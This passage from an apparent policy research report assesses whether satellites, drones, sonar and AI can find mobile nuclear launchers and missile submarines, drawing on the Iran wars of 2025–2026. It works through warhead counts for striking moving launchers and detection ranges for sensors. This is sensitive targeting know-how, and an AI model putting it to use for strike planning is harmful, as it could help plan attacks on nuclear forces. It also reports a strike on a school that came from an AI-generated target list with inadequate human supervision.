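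The U.S. Space Force wants $1 billion in fiscal 2027 to buy satellites that track targets on the ground and more than $1 billion for further research, according to Defense Daily's *Space Force Requests More Than $8 Billion For Space-Based AMTI*. Northrop Grumman is building the system. Aviation Week's *USSF Preps First Space Surveillance Squadron Before New MTI Launches* reports that the Space Force set up its first operational unit for tracking moving targets from space in 2026. An earlier attempt, Discoverer II, ended in 2001 because of its cost and management, before any satellite flew. Defense Daily's *U.S. Space Force Pins Hopes on Space-Based Radar Systems* notes that Air Force leaders now say they have the problem much better under control but have not explained why.

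Much more money is going to a separate programme for satellites that track aircraft, and the two are easily confused. SpaceX has a $4.16 billion contract for a constellation due by 2028, according to Military Times' *SpaceX awarded $4 billion Space Force contract to track airborne threats* (2026), and the Space Force wants another $7 billion for this work in fiscal 2027. MeriTalk's *Space Force Awards $615M for Second Round of Aircraft-Tracking Satellite Contracts* lists the targets as aircraft, drones and cruise missiles. An airliner moves more than 20 times as fast as a launcher on a road, so success in tracking aircraft would be little evidence that satellites can track launchers.

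Fetter and Sankaran wrote in 2024 that China had launched more than 400 satellites in about two years, and they described a coordinated Chinese effort to use satellites for military surveillance and targeting. The United States has no land-based mobile launchers to find, but the satellites could show American submarines leaving port or bombers moving to other airfields. China could also use them to search for India's mobile launchers.

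### Lieber and Press on North Korea's roads

Lieber and Press summarised their 2017 argument in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. To show how much accuracy has improved, they estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance today. They argue that concealment is also losing its value because sensors have become more varied and persistent and can pass data to commanders much faster than in the 1991 Gulf War. They accept that finding mobile missiles is still a major challenge, but argue that it is becoming easier and that a state rich enough to hunt for missiles can usually outspend the state hiding them.

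Their main example is North Korea. They reached their 97 per cent estimate for eight radar drones and 20 satellites by overlaying the sensors' coverage on a map of the country's roads. The drones are essential to that result because each can circle over one area for hours. The 21 large satellites in the 2007 study could detect a moving vehicle in North Korea at most 64 per cent of the time. But Fetter and Sankaran point out that radar aircraft cannot fly over an enemy's territory in peacetime, and that air defences threaten them in war.

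Satellites watching the roads also cannot see a launcher that is underground. Beyond Parallel, a project that studies satellite images of North Korean bases, finds that nearly all the country's missile bases have underground shelters for launchers. Most of the bases are in the mountains, often in narrow, dead-end valleys. These valleys make the bases hard to see into, but they may also help an attacker, because a launcher probably has only one way out.

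North Korea is adding launchers as well. 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) counts more than 200 for short- and medium-range missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and expects many more. That count may be low, since Arms Control Wonk's *ktssming them softly* reports that Kim Jong Un attended a ceremony in August 2024 to hand over 250 launchers for just one type of missile. Many would carry conventional missiles, but an attacker who could not tell them apart from the nuclear ones would have to follow them all. An Inside Science article about Lieber's work mentions building more weapons and spreading them over more places as a likely response to better surveillance.

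The North Korean result does not carry over easily to Russia or China. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, notes that Lieber and Press acknowledge this in a footnote, but thinks readers could still overestimate how exposed mobile launchers are. China is about 80 times the size of North Korea, and Russia about 140 times. If each area the size of North Korea required eight drones, China would require about 640. The true number would be smaller because launchers do not operate across the whole country, but many of the drones would have to spend hours deep inside defended airspace.

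Satellites can fly over Russia and China freely, but aircraft would face strong air defences, so an attacker would have to rely on satellites much more there than in North Korea. Lieber and Press's argument is therefore strongest for small countries with weak air defences. They similarly expect the most powerful states to keep forces that can survive, while weaker ones struggle to do so.

### From the last sighting to the strike

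A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 20 kilometres in the 30 minutes a missile might take to arrive. Even if the attacker fires as soon as a satellite spots the launcher, it could be anywhere in an area of about 1,260 square kilometres by the time the missile lands. If a nuclear explosion destroys any launcher within three kilometres, each warhead covers about 28 square kilometres. Covering the whole area would take at least 45 warheads, and more than 50 once the circles overlap enough to leave no gaps.

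If the launcher can only drive along a single road, the attacker has to cover 40 kilometres of it, 20 in each direction. Each warhead covers a six-kilometre stretch, so seven are enough.

Both numbers come from the distance the launcher can drive divided by the lethal radius, here 20/3, or about 6.7. Along a road, the attacker needs that many warheads, rounded up. In open country, the attacker needs the square of that ratio, so doubling the delay quadruples the number of warheads.

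| Time since last sighting | Distance the launcher could drive | Minimum warheads in open country | Warheads along one road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 5 | 3 |
| 15 minutes | 10 km | 12 | 4 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 45 | 7 |
| 60 minutes | 40 km | 178 | 14 |

The delay includes the time needed to process the image, identify the launcher and order the strike. If these steps took five minutes, the minimum number of warheads needed in open country would rise from 45 to 61. Launching from a submarine close to the enemy's coast could shorten the missile's flight, which would reduce the number of warheads needed far more than a small improvement in the sensors.

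The number of warheads needed to destroy a whole force of mobile missiles depends heavily on the terrain. If each of China's 132 mobile intercontinental missiles took 45 warheads to destroy, an attacker would need 5,940, but the United States has about 1,670 long-range warheads deployed. If each took seven, the attacker would need 924. Adding two for each of China's 343 silos would bring the total to 1,610, nearly the entire deployed American force, leaving almost none to deter Russia.

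Destroying a moving launcher would probably take between seven and 45 warheads. Most roads have junctions, and each junction adds stretches of road to cover. But a heavy launcher cannot cross open country at 40 kilometres an hour. At 18 kilometres an hour, it could get only nine kilometres away in half an hour, and nine warheads might be enough. Driving that slowly would, however, make the launcher harder for moving-target radar to detect.

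The lethal radius is also uncertain, since it depends on the size of the explosion and how easily the blast overturns the vehicle. If the radius were two kilometres instead of three, an attacker would need at least 100 warheads in open country.

These figures all assume that the launcher is moving. One accurate warhead is enough to destroy a launcher parked in the open if it stays there until the warhead arrives. Suppose that each of 132 launchers moves once every six hours, at times unrelated to the others. Each launcher then has a one-in-12 chance of setting off during a 30-minute flight, so about 11 would escape on average, and the chance that none would is about one in 100,000. More could escape if their crews had warning of the attack. If a crew received the alert five minutes after the attacker's launch and needed five more to start driving, it would have 20 minutes to get away, and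 the attacker would need at least 20 warheads to cover the area the launcher could have reached in open country.

### Changing a missile's target in flight

An attacker could avoid using many of these warheads by sending the missile the launcher's new position during flight. The launcher would then have only the time since the last update to move away, rather than the whole flight. If that update came three minutes before impact, the launcher could drive only two kilometres, which is within the assumed lethal radius, so one warhead would be enough.

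An ordinary ballistic missile could not use such a late update. Its upper stage can adjust course before it releases the warheads, but the warheads cannot steer after that. If the release came eight minutes into a 30-minute flight, an update just before it would still leave the launcher 22 minutes to drive. The minimum number of warheads needed in open country would fall from 45 to 24. One warhead would be enough only if it could steer during its descent and receive new coordinates late in flight.

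The satellites would also have to track every launcher while the attacking missiles were in flight. If they lost track of a launcher for a few minutes, the software could mistake a nearby truck for it, and the targeting update would then send the warhead to the wrong vehicle.

Nuclear forces have generally avoided radio links to missiles in flight because an enemy might jam a target update or send a false one. The same fear is a reason not to give nuclear missiles a self-destruct command for use after launch, even though it could stop a mistaken attack. Encryption reduces the danger, but a government would have to rely on it at the start of a nuclear war, against an enemy that may have spent years looking for a flaw.

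Some conventional cruise missiles already accept new targets in flight, and a mistake with one would be less catastrophic. But they fly at about 900 kilometres an hour, so one fired from 450 kilometres away takes half an hour to arrive. To hit launchers deep inside Russia or China within half an hour, the attacker would need aircraft well inside the enemy's borders before the strike began.

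## What did the wars with Iran show about hunting mobile launchers?

For three decades, the standard example of hunting mobile launchers was the 1991 search for Iraq's Scuds, which ended without one confirmed success from the air. The political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argued in 2014 that this was a poor guide to nuclear war because the stakes and the available intelligence would be so different. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds a closer parallel in Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025. Israel had prepared for years and soon had aircraft circling over Iran's missile bases.

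### Israel's campaign of June 2025

Iran kept most of its missiles in mountain tunnels that it calls missile cities. Thick rock protected the missiles from bombs, but crews had to drive them outside to fire. Crews also needed time to prepare the missiles, because the bases stored warheads separately from missile bodies, as Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle's *The 12 Day War, Part II* (2025) points out. Iran expected its air defences to give them that time.

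Israel opened the war on 13 June with about 200 fighters, which struck more than 100 targets in three and a half hours, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive*. The strikes killed the commander of Iran's missile force and several senior subordinates, and crippled air defences in the west. Other strikes blocked tunnel entrances at bases near the Iraqi border. Armed drones then stayed overhead around the clock to catch any launcher that came out. The institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) attributes the result to Iran's weak air defences, which left launchers unprotected outside the tunnels.

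Iran had reportedly planned to respond with about 1,000 missiles at once. Its first salvo came 16 hours after the attack began. It fired about 200 missiles that night and around 500 in the whole war. Iran fell short of its plan partly because launchers had been destroyed, but also because it had lost the commanders and communications it needed to coordinate a large salvo from several bases.

On 16 June the Israeli military said it had destroyed more than 120 launchers, a third of Iran's total, according to JNS's *Over a third of Iran's missile launchers destroyed* (2025). *Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle* describes the true number as unclear. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) relayed an Israeli statement that the strikes had pushed some launch units from western into central Iran, a longer flight for Israel's slow drones. Ynet's *Game-changer partnership* reports that Iran's launch network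 had not seriously prepared for a surprise attack, a mistake another country might not make.

### Watching the tunnel exits in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked together on 28 February 2026. By then Iran had spread its launchers over many more sites, and its crews had learned to fire faster.

Launching still exposed Iran's missile crews. They could load a missile and enter its flight data underground in as little as an hour, according to The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran’s ballistic missile crews* (2026). Once outside, they needed about ten minutes to launch from a prepared site and up to 30 minutes more from a roadside or field. When the missile took off, satellites detected its heat and relayed the position to drones and fighters while the crew tried to hide a vehicle up to 20 metres long.

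In JNS's *Inside the Israeli Air Force’s hunt for Iran’s launchers* (2026), Israeli aircrews described how drones patrolled for hours to "hold" possible launch sites and fighters with heavier bombs blocked the tunnels. Intelligence staff also used Iran's firing patterns to choose targets. They assumed a site was blocked if it had been silent for several days, and made a site the next target if it had fired three days running.

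This search was much easier than the one satellites would face in China. The attackers already knew where many of the tunnel exits were, so they could watch those instead of every road in the country. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile researcher writing for the policy institute CEPA, likewise credits drones overhead and prewar intelligence on bases and dispersal routes.

Iran also hid some launchers in barns, in thickets and under bridges. *Iranian ballistic missile launchers taken out in US strikes* (Hilotin, 2026) describes American thermal-camera footage of strikes on launchers under bridges and trees and in towns. Such footage shows that the attackers could find some hidden launchers, but not how many they missed. Even a well-hidden launcher needed new missiles after firing, and the trucks that brought them could reveal its location.

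### What the Maven Smart System did

American commanders used the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's data-fusion software, to choose targets and weapons. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model built in, could list targets by type, such as missile batteries, and rank them by importance. After a strike, Maven could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

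The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Maven can reportedly process about 5,000 a day, so the campaign was probably limited by shortages of aircraft, bombs and confirmed sightings rather than by computing speed.

Maven's contribution to the hunt for launchers is unknown. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, praised AI tools for sifting huge amounts of data in seconds. But Klare does not say how many launchers Maven helped find or how many false targets it flagged. Israel's drone crews credited intelligence staff. The wars are therefore much better evidence that persistent drones and good intelligence help find launchers than that AI does.

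Faster targeting also did not correct bad data. On 28 February an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. A preliminary military assessment found that intelligence maps still showed the site as part of a military base, and that the site had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology.

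### How many launchers did Iran lose?

On 11 March Israel's military assessed that only about a third of Iran's launchers still worked (Vilches Arguello, 2026, *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses*). In early April Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported that American intelligence believed about half were intact (*US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*).

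The estimates then rose. Business Standard's *Iran's missile, drone arsenal rebound despite US, Israeli strikes* reported that Iran dug out about 100 launchers after the early April ceasefire. Two stories carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer in May put the surviving share higher still: *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump’s Hormuz blockade for months*, from the Washington Post, and *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*, from the New York Times.

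| Date in 2026 | Whose estimate | What it counted | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 9 March | Israel | Launchers destroyed | More than 300 | The Irish Times |
| 11 March | Israel | Working launchers, mobile and fixed | About 160 of 500 | Vilches Arguello |
| About 23 March | Israel | Launchers out of use | About 335, or 70 per cent of launch capacity | JNS |
| Early April | Israel | Working launchers, without buried ones | 20–25 per cent | Britzky and colleagues |
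| Early April | United States | Intact launchers, possibly with buried ones | About 50 per cent | Britzky and colleagues |
| About 20 April | United States | Launchers available after Iran dug some out | About 60 per cent | Business Standard |
| Early May | United States | Mobile launchers Iran still had | About 75 per cent | The Philadelphia Inquirer (Washington Post) |
| Early May | United States | Mobile launchers Iran still fielded | About 70 per cent | The Philadelphia Inquirer (New York Times) |

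Much of the disagreement is about launchers that were out of action but not destroyed. Israel left launchers trapped behind collapsed tunnel entrances out of its count of survivors because they could not fire. The American count may have included them, since they might work once the entrances were cleared.

The Israeli figures for 11 March may be consistent with the American ones for May. Israel thought the strikes had destroyed about a third of Iran's 500 launchers and damaged another third too badly to use. If Iran later repaired or dug out the damaged third, it would have had about 67 per cent of its launchers, close to the 70 per cent in the American assessment. The match is rough, because strikes continued for four more weeks and Iran may have added launchers. The Soufan Center's *Iran's Missile and Drone Arsenal Remains Potent* (2026) relays reports that some of the "destroyed" launchers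 were decoys.

The United States had few bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for possible wars with North Korea and China, so it often sealed launchers inside underground sites by blocking the entrances instead of trying to destroy the whole site. Iran sometimes reopened a site within hours. A CNN investigation cited by The Soufan Center found that strikes had hit 77 per cent of the visible tunnel entrances, but that activity at those sites soon resumed. By early May, about 90 per cent of Iran's underground missile sites were at least partly usable again.

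The American percentages are hard to convert into numbers of launchers. Business Standard applies them to an Israeli prewar estimate of 470. If half of those survived and Iran then dug out another 100, it would have 335, or 71 per cent of the prewar force rather than the reported 60. Perhaps the half counted as surviving already included some of the buried launchers, or American analysts started from a different total.

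The prewar total is doubtful. If 120 launchers were a third of Iran's force in June 2025, Iran had about 360 before that war and at most 240 after it. Eight months later, Israel estimated that Iran had 470 to 500. Iran may have doubled its force in that time, or the earlier count may have missed many launchers or covered fewer types. A state could not rely on a disarming strike with that much doubt about how many launchers it had to destroy.

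Later reports are vaguer. In October, Israeli officials thought that Iran had restored a significant portion of its launchers but did not know how many it could use immediately, according to World Israel News' *Iran has 2,000 ballistic missiles, is working to rebuild terror proxies* (2026). In November, American intelligence estimated that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, a count that does not include launchers. It had low confidence in this estimate because stored and ready missiles are hard to track, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026). On 10 November, Iran released footage of what it called a new underground base full of missiles and launchers, but Croucher's *How Iran can still build missiles* (2026) cautions that the site may not be new.

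### Why a 90 per cent fall in missile fire is not a 90 per cent loss

On 19 March the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that Iranian ballistic missile attacks on American forces had fallen by 90 per cent. Iranian missile fire did fall early in the war, from as many as 165 ballistic missiles at the United Arab Emirates on the first day to seven on the sixth.

But if half of the launchers were intact, a 90 per cent fall in firing means each fired, on average, a fifth as often as before. Some launchers were stuck underground, and some crews probably stayed inside because drones were overhead. American officials also believed that Iran was firing slowly to save missiles.

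Assuming that launchers that had stopped firing had been destroyed led to at least one bad forecast. In early March an analyst quoted by National Security Journal calculated from Israel's figure of about 150 remaining launchers that, at the current rate of loss, Iran would be unable to fire from mobile launchers by the end of the week. But Iran fired 15 ballistic missiles at the Emirates on 26 March (Stewart, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Can Only Confirm About a Third of Iran's Missile Arsenal Destroyed*) and 18 on 3 April.

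Preventing launchers from firing is valuable in a conventional war because each missile that stays in its tunnel means one fewer strike that day. It is much less valuable against a nuclear force, which could wait a week, dig out a few launchers and still destroy several cities.

### How much would carry over to a nuclear war?

Air forces have clearly become better at hunting mobile launchers since 1991. Even if Iran kept 70 to 75 per cent of its launchers, it lost roughly 120 to 150 out of 470 to 500, whereas the Scud hunt in Iraq produced no confirmed kills from the air. Hoffmann writes in CEPA that Israel's 2025 campaign was arguably the first air campaign to hit mobile launchers successfully at scale. Iran's losses weaken the case for citing the Scud hunt as proof that mobile launchers are safe.

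Part of the explanation may be that so many of Iran's launchers had to come out of known tunnels. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea’s Nuclear and Missile Forces* (2026) notes that camouflaged launchers dispersed in the field have usually survived, even when the enemy controlled the air. It is not publicly known how many of Iran's launchers were in the field and how many in tunnels, so the losses cannot be used to tell which was safer.

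China also relies on tunnels, so the Iranian experience is relevant there. CSIS used a model that the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang developed in 2020, in which China moves its mobile missiles to underground sites during a crisis. CSIS found that an American nuclear strike in the 2030s could leave at most 22 launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads, even if China were on high alert. That result depends on assumed chances of detecting each launcher, which were not measured in the wars with Iran. CSIS also warns against such a strike, because it would use up warheads needed to deter Russia, and because the United States could not count on controlling the air over China.

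The time available is an even larger difference. Israel disabled about 335 launchers in 24 days, or 14 a day. At that pace it would take more than nine days to disable China's 132 mobile intercontinental missiles, but a disarming strike would have to destroy them all within minutes. Despite the hunt, Iran had fired about 2,100 ballistic missiles by 6 April. If Iran had been a nuclear power, any of them might have carried a nuclear warhead.

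The attackers in Iran could also try again after a miss. An Israeli drone operator told JNS that on the first day, two drones needed five shots to destroy two launchers. Both missiles were already upright and could have launched within seconds. On the way, the operator had watched two other missiles launch towards Israel.

Russia's mobile launchers would probably offer fewer chances to strike them than Iran's did, since their crews do not have to attach a warhead before firing. But a nuclear attacker would not need to aim as precisely as Israel did with drones, because a nuclear warhead could destroy a launcher even if it exploded kilometres away.

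A campaign like the one in 2026 would also be hard to launch by surprise. The United States spent about a month moving ships and aircraft to the Middle East beforehand, according to 38 North. Russia or China would notice a similar build-up and could disperse its launchers before the first strike.

North Korea resembles Iran more than Russia or China does. It depends heavily on mobile launchers and underground bases, and it would probably lose control of its airspace early in a war. 38 North expects it to respond with more launchers and decoys, and perhaps with many small bunkers instead of a few large bases. It may also send launchers into the field as soon as American forces begin to gather, which the United States and South Korea could mistake for preparation to fire. The Korea Economic Institute's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* warns that the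 war could make North Korea more willing to use nuclear weapons early.

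## Can new sensors and AI find ballistic missile submarines at sea?

Israeli and American drones could hunt Iran's launchers because cameras and radar work well through air. Seawater blocks radar almost completely and absorbs light within a few hundred metres, so satellites cannot detect a submarine at patrol depth the way they can detect a vehicle on a road. Navies mostly listen for submarines instead.

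Anti-submarine warfare (ASW) means finding, following and destroying submarines. Analysts call it strategic ASW when the targets are ballistic missile submarines. These steel vessels, about 170 metres long and 13 metres wide, make sound, distort the Earth's magnetic field and leave a wake. A hunter has to detect one of these effects from far enough away to search a large area in a reasonable time.

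### Sonar

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up the sound of a submarine's machinery and propeller without revealing the listener. Broadband listening measures the total noise over many frequencies, while narrowband listening isolates the steady tones of rotating machinery. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites a 2021 Chinese naval study that calculated how far away American sonar could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, near Okinawa.

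| Sonar | Listening method | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed behind a ship | Broadband | 1–3 km | 3–46 km |
| Towed behind a ship | Narrowband | 1–6 km | 4–49 km |
| Large array on the seabed | Broadband | 5–52 km | 50–89 km |
| Large array on the seabed | Narrowband | 30–63 km | 52–90 km |

The strait is 250 kilometres wide. By these figures, a line of two to five seabed arrays could cover it with narrowband listening, even against a slow submarine. Broadband listening in poor conditions would require 25 arrays. Detection ranges would be shorter for submarines quieter than China's.

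Detection ranges vary so much partly because of the sea. In open water, the intensity of a sound falls roughly with the square of the distance, so a submarine that emits a hundredth of the sound is audible only a tenth as far away. Louder background noise also shortens the range. Stefanick notes that noise in the deep South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer, which by this simple rule would change the range tenfold. Sound also bounces off the seabed and bends where the water temperature changes. East of the Chinese island of Hainan, a small change in direction can weaken a sound by an extra factor of 100 to 1,000. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) argues that warming will alter how sound travels underwater and so affect submarine hunting.

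Modern nuclear submarines are quiet enough that they occasionally run into each other. The British submarine Vanguard and the French Triomphant, which both carry nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can detect even a silent submarine. The sound spreads out in both directions, so the echo weakens with roughly the fourth power of the distance. Doubling the range therefore takes about 16 times the power. The submarine's crew hears the pulse after only one trip, usually from much farther away than the searcher can detect the submarine, so they can turn away in time. Coatings that absorb sound shorten the detection range further. In the Yellow Sea, a typical range for one common frequency is 3.5 to 5 kilometres.

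A navy can make active sonar harder to avoid by placing silent receivers away from the source, an arrangement known as multistatic sonar. A submarine's crew can then tell where a sonar pulse came from but not where the receivers are. This works best in the navy's own waters, where it can leave the equipment in place and has little reason to hide it.

### Magnetic sensors

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and an aircraft flying low over the water can measure the change. But the distortion falls with the cube of the distance from the submarine, so a sensor 1,000 times more sensitive detects it only ten times farther away.

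Coy (2025), in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, a bachelor's thesis at MIT, estimates the range from a standard formula:

d = (μ₀m / 2πB)^(1/3)

Here d is the detection range, m is the submarine's strength as a magnet, B is the smallest change in the magnetic field that the sensor can detect, and μ₀ is a physical constant. A detector now in production for US Navy helicopters has a range of 1.2 kilometres, according to its manufacturer. Hospitals use much more sensitive instruments to measure the brain's magnetic fields. If one of those worked equally well over the sea, the formula would give a range of about 10 kilometres.

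The hospital instrument would work less well on an aircraft, because the sea, the Earth and the aircraft all produce magnetic noise. In one airborne test, the noise that engineers could not filter out was still about 100 times larger than the instrument's limit. If B in the formula is set to that noise level, the range falls to about 2.7 kilometres, and a better sensor would not increase it.

Quantum sensors measure magnetic fields by their effect on atoms or superconducting circuits. The helicopter detector is already a quantum sensor. Rand (2023), in *Schrodinger's Technology Is Here and Not*, expected such sensors to improve submarine detection gradually over ten years rather than revolutionize it, although they are often described as the technology that will expose submarines. Rand also warns that states may overinvest in them as a hedge, which could push rivals to compete whether or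 not the sensors work.

Even a sensor with a range of 10 kilometres would cover only 314 square kilometres. American missile submarines can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres, and watching 30 million would take about 95,000 such sensors, before allowing for overlap in their coverage. With a range of 2.7 kilometres, it would take about 1.3 million. Seabed sonar with a range of 30 kilometres would need about 10,600 arrays, which helps explain why navies still rely mainly on sound.

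Aircraft could cover the area with fewer sensors by sweeping it. An aircraft flying at 400 kilometres an hour with a detection range of 10 kilometres would sweep 8,000 square kilometres an hour. A hundred such aircraft, kept constantly in the air, would need about 37 hours for one pass over 30 million square kilometres. In that time, a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could travel 370 kilometres, perhaps into water the aircraft had already searched.

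A submarine's electric field and gravity are even less useful for detecting it. Sensors can distinguish the electric field from natural noise only within tens of metres, and Stefanick sees no advantage in measuring a submarine's gravity instead of its magnetism.

### Radar and lasers from above

Radar cannot penetrate seawater, but it can measure the roughness of the surface. A moving submarine leaves turbulence behind it and creates internal waves, which travel along the boundaries between layers of water. Some of this motion can reach the surface well behind the submarine, where synthetic aperture radar sometimes detects it.

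American and Soviet scientists began working on detecting submarine wakes with radar in the 1970s. More recently, Chinese researchers simulated radar images of these wakes and found that the chance of detection drops sharply when the submarine is slow or deep, or when the wind is strong. It also drops when the radar's distance from the wake is large relative to the radar's own speed. Missile submarines on patrol are slow and deep. Stefanick found no evidence that a satellite could detect them reliably without producing many false alarms. The method may work better against attack submarines, which hunt other vessels, when they move fast through shallow seas.

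Lidar measures distance with pulses of laser light, some of which can penetrate clear water. Guanlan, a Chinese ocean-science project, plans to use lidar from satellites, and reports of a Chinese lidar meant to find submarines 500 metres down have caused some alarm.

Stefanick estimated how powerful a laser such a satellite would need. The satellite moves at about 7 kilometres a second, so it passes over a submarine ten metres wide in about 1.4 thousandths of a second. To hit the submarine with three pulses in that time, the laser would have to fire about 2,000 times a second. At one joule per pulse, it would need about two kilowatts of power, whereas laser weapons start at around ten kilowatts.

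The power might be achievable, but the laser would scan only a thin line. If the lines were 100 metres apart, one satellite would need about 500 days of continuous scanning to cover 30 million square kilometres once. Clouds would often interrupt the scanning, since they cover half to four-fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Any other object ten metres across would produce a false alarm.

### What AI adds to passive sonar

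AI is most promising for passive sonar, because part of the difficulty is recognizing a submarine's sound. A neural network can learn to pick out a submarine in a recording that also contains cargo ships, whales and waves. Software can also combine faint signals, and Breaking Defense (2024) describes algorithms that piece together sounds from scores of scattered sensors.

Normally each sensor's software checks only that sensor's recordings for a submarine, then sends a short report. Combining the sensors' raw recordings first makes it possible to detect weaker sounds, but it requires sending far more data, which is difficult underwater.

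Software can also find a weak sound by averaging over a longer time, but random noise falls only with the square root of that time. Doubling the distance cuts the signal to a quarter, so the sonar has to listen 16 times as long to detect it. If it needed one minute before, it now needs 16, during which the submarine may turn and the water between it and the sonar will change. A neural network can make better use of the recording than older software did, but noise in the sea still limits what it can detect.

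False alarms are as big a problem here as in the search for launchers, because a navy searching a large area has to decide thousands or even millions of times an hour whether a sound is a submarine. Stefanick points out that above a certain density of false alarms, tracking software loses its targets even with unlimited computing power.

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, reviewed the main candidate technologies and concluded that only AI analysis of passive sonar data can improve detection, and only gradually. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades. According to an earlier research summary, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, the other technologies fall short because quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the problems that now limit detection, while satellites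 and lidar would need implausibly large advances.

Sanchez assessed the AI using unclassified research, but navies keep their best sonar results secret. Stefanick, reviewing similar work, found that neural networks did best when engineers combined them with models of ocean physics, but that they still did worse as the signal weakened relative to the noise. Nobody has published a thorough test of how well they perform when the place or season changes. Secret software may be considerably better, but noise limits it too.

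### How long would a search take?

Stefanick works through an example that favours the hunters. Ten American attack submarines search three million square kilometres of Russian or Chinese home waters for five missile submarines. The hunters know which fifth of the area each missile submarine is in, their sonar detects everything within 10 kilometres, there are no false alarms, and nobody interferes with the search.

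An attack submarine moving quietly at 10 kilometres an hour sweeps 200 square kilometres an hour. Two of them could search 600,000 square kilometres in about 63 days, and would find all five missile submarines there if those stayed still. But a moving submarine can wander into water that has already been searched, so the chance of finding any one of them within t days is about 1 − e^(−t/63), which takes about 180 days to reach 95 per cent. The chance of finding all five is about 10 per cent after 60 days and 77 per cent after 180.

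As a rough estimate, if AI let the sonar detect a sound half as strong, its range would grow by about 41 per cent and the search would shrink from 180 days to about 127. To cut the search to 18 days, the sonar would have to detect a sound a hundredth as strong.

American missile submarines patrol an area about ten times as large. At the same rate, ten attack submarines would need about five years to have a 95 per cent chance of finding any given missile submarine.

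A navy can avoid having to search for submarines at sea by following each one from the moment it leaves port. The United States did this to Soviet submarines during the Cold War, when the commander of its Pacific Fleet believed that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". American submarines had to be quieter and faster than the ones they followed, and Stefanick doubts that they will regain such a large lead over Russia or China. Underwater drones might follow submarines instead, but they would have to keep up with a nuclear submarine for months.

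### Bastions and seabed sensors

Russia and China keep most of their missile submarines in bastions, home waters that they defend with aircraft, ships, mines and attack submarines. Russia's bastions are in the Barents and Kara Seas in the Arctic and the Sea of Okhotsk in the Pacific. China's probably include the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea.

Stefanick argues that new technology will protect submarines in these waters more than it threatens them. The defender can run cables to shore, replace broken sensors and use active sonar freely, while the intruder has to stay silent. AI also helps the defender more, because the defender's sensors record the same stretch of sea all year. The defender knows which of its own vessels were passing, so it has labelled recordings for training AI.

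While an attack submarine searches a bastion for missile submarines, the defender's sensors search for it. If the defender is *a* times as likely as the intruder to make a detection in any given hour, the chance that the defender detects the intruder first is *a*/(*a* + 1). With enough sensors to make *a* equal to three, that chance is 75 per cent. A missile submarine can also deliberately lead a pursuer across the sensors, even if its crew only suspects it is being followed.

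This argument depends on the defender still controlling the air and sea above the bastion, and on its cables and shore stations surviving. They might not survive a long war. Defending the bastion also occupies ships and attack submarines that Russia or China would want elsewhere.

Russia and China are both building underwater sensors. Russia has been developing a seabed system called Harmony, and it placed part of another fixed sonar 160 kilometres from the coast in 2016. In 2017 Chinese state media announced a plan to spend about $300 million over five years on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas.

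*China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, by Graham and Singer, describes a larger Chinese plan with five layers of sensors, from the seabed to space. In a joint exercise near Vladivostok in August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces shared ocean data and tracks of ships and aircraft in real time. Graham and Singer see this as an early demonstration of a system that China wants to extend across several seas and oceans. Such a system needs fast data sharing, but the exercise is not evidence that the system can find a quiet submarine trying to hide.

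For now, the network mainly endangers American attack submarines that come close to China. American missile submarines can stay thousands of kilometres away. To threaten the missile submarines, China would have to place sensors across much of the Pacific, where the United States could see the sensors arriving and jam or cut them.

### The case for transparent oceans

The best-known study on the other side is *Transparent Oceans* (2020), from the Australian National University, by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues. It puts the chance that the oceans will become transparent by the 2050s at 80 per cent, or 88 per cent if submarine designers make no further progress in avoiding detection. Better concealment therefore makes only a small difference in the study's results.

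Bradbury and colleagues expect future navies to build dense networks of sensors that measure sound, magnetism, chemistry, biology and more, and to compare the results with a detailed model of the ocean. A submarine would then have to avoid standing out in any of these measurements. Cold War designers made submarines much quieter, but Bradbury and colleagues doubt that later designers can do as well against so many methods at once. They also caution against assuming that today's list of sensors is complete, because science often produces surprises.

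The 80 per cent figure comes from researchers' judgements, not from a simulation of submarines or sensors. At a workshop in 2019, the researchers listed ten issues, such as batteries, underwater communication and new sensors. They judged how likely progress on one was to cause progress on another, usually choosing 75 or 90 per cent. They then added opinions based on 16 publications and used intelligence-analysis software to combine everything into one probability.

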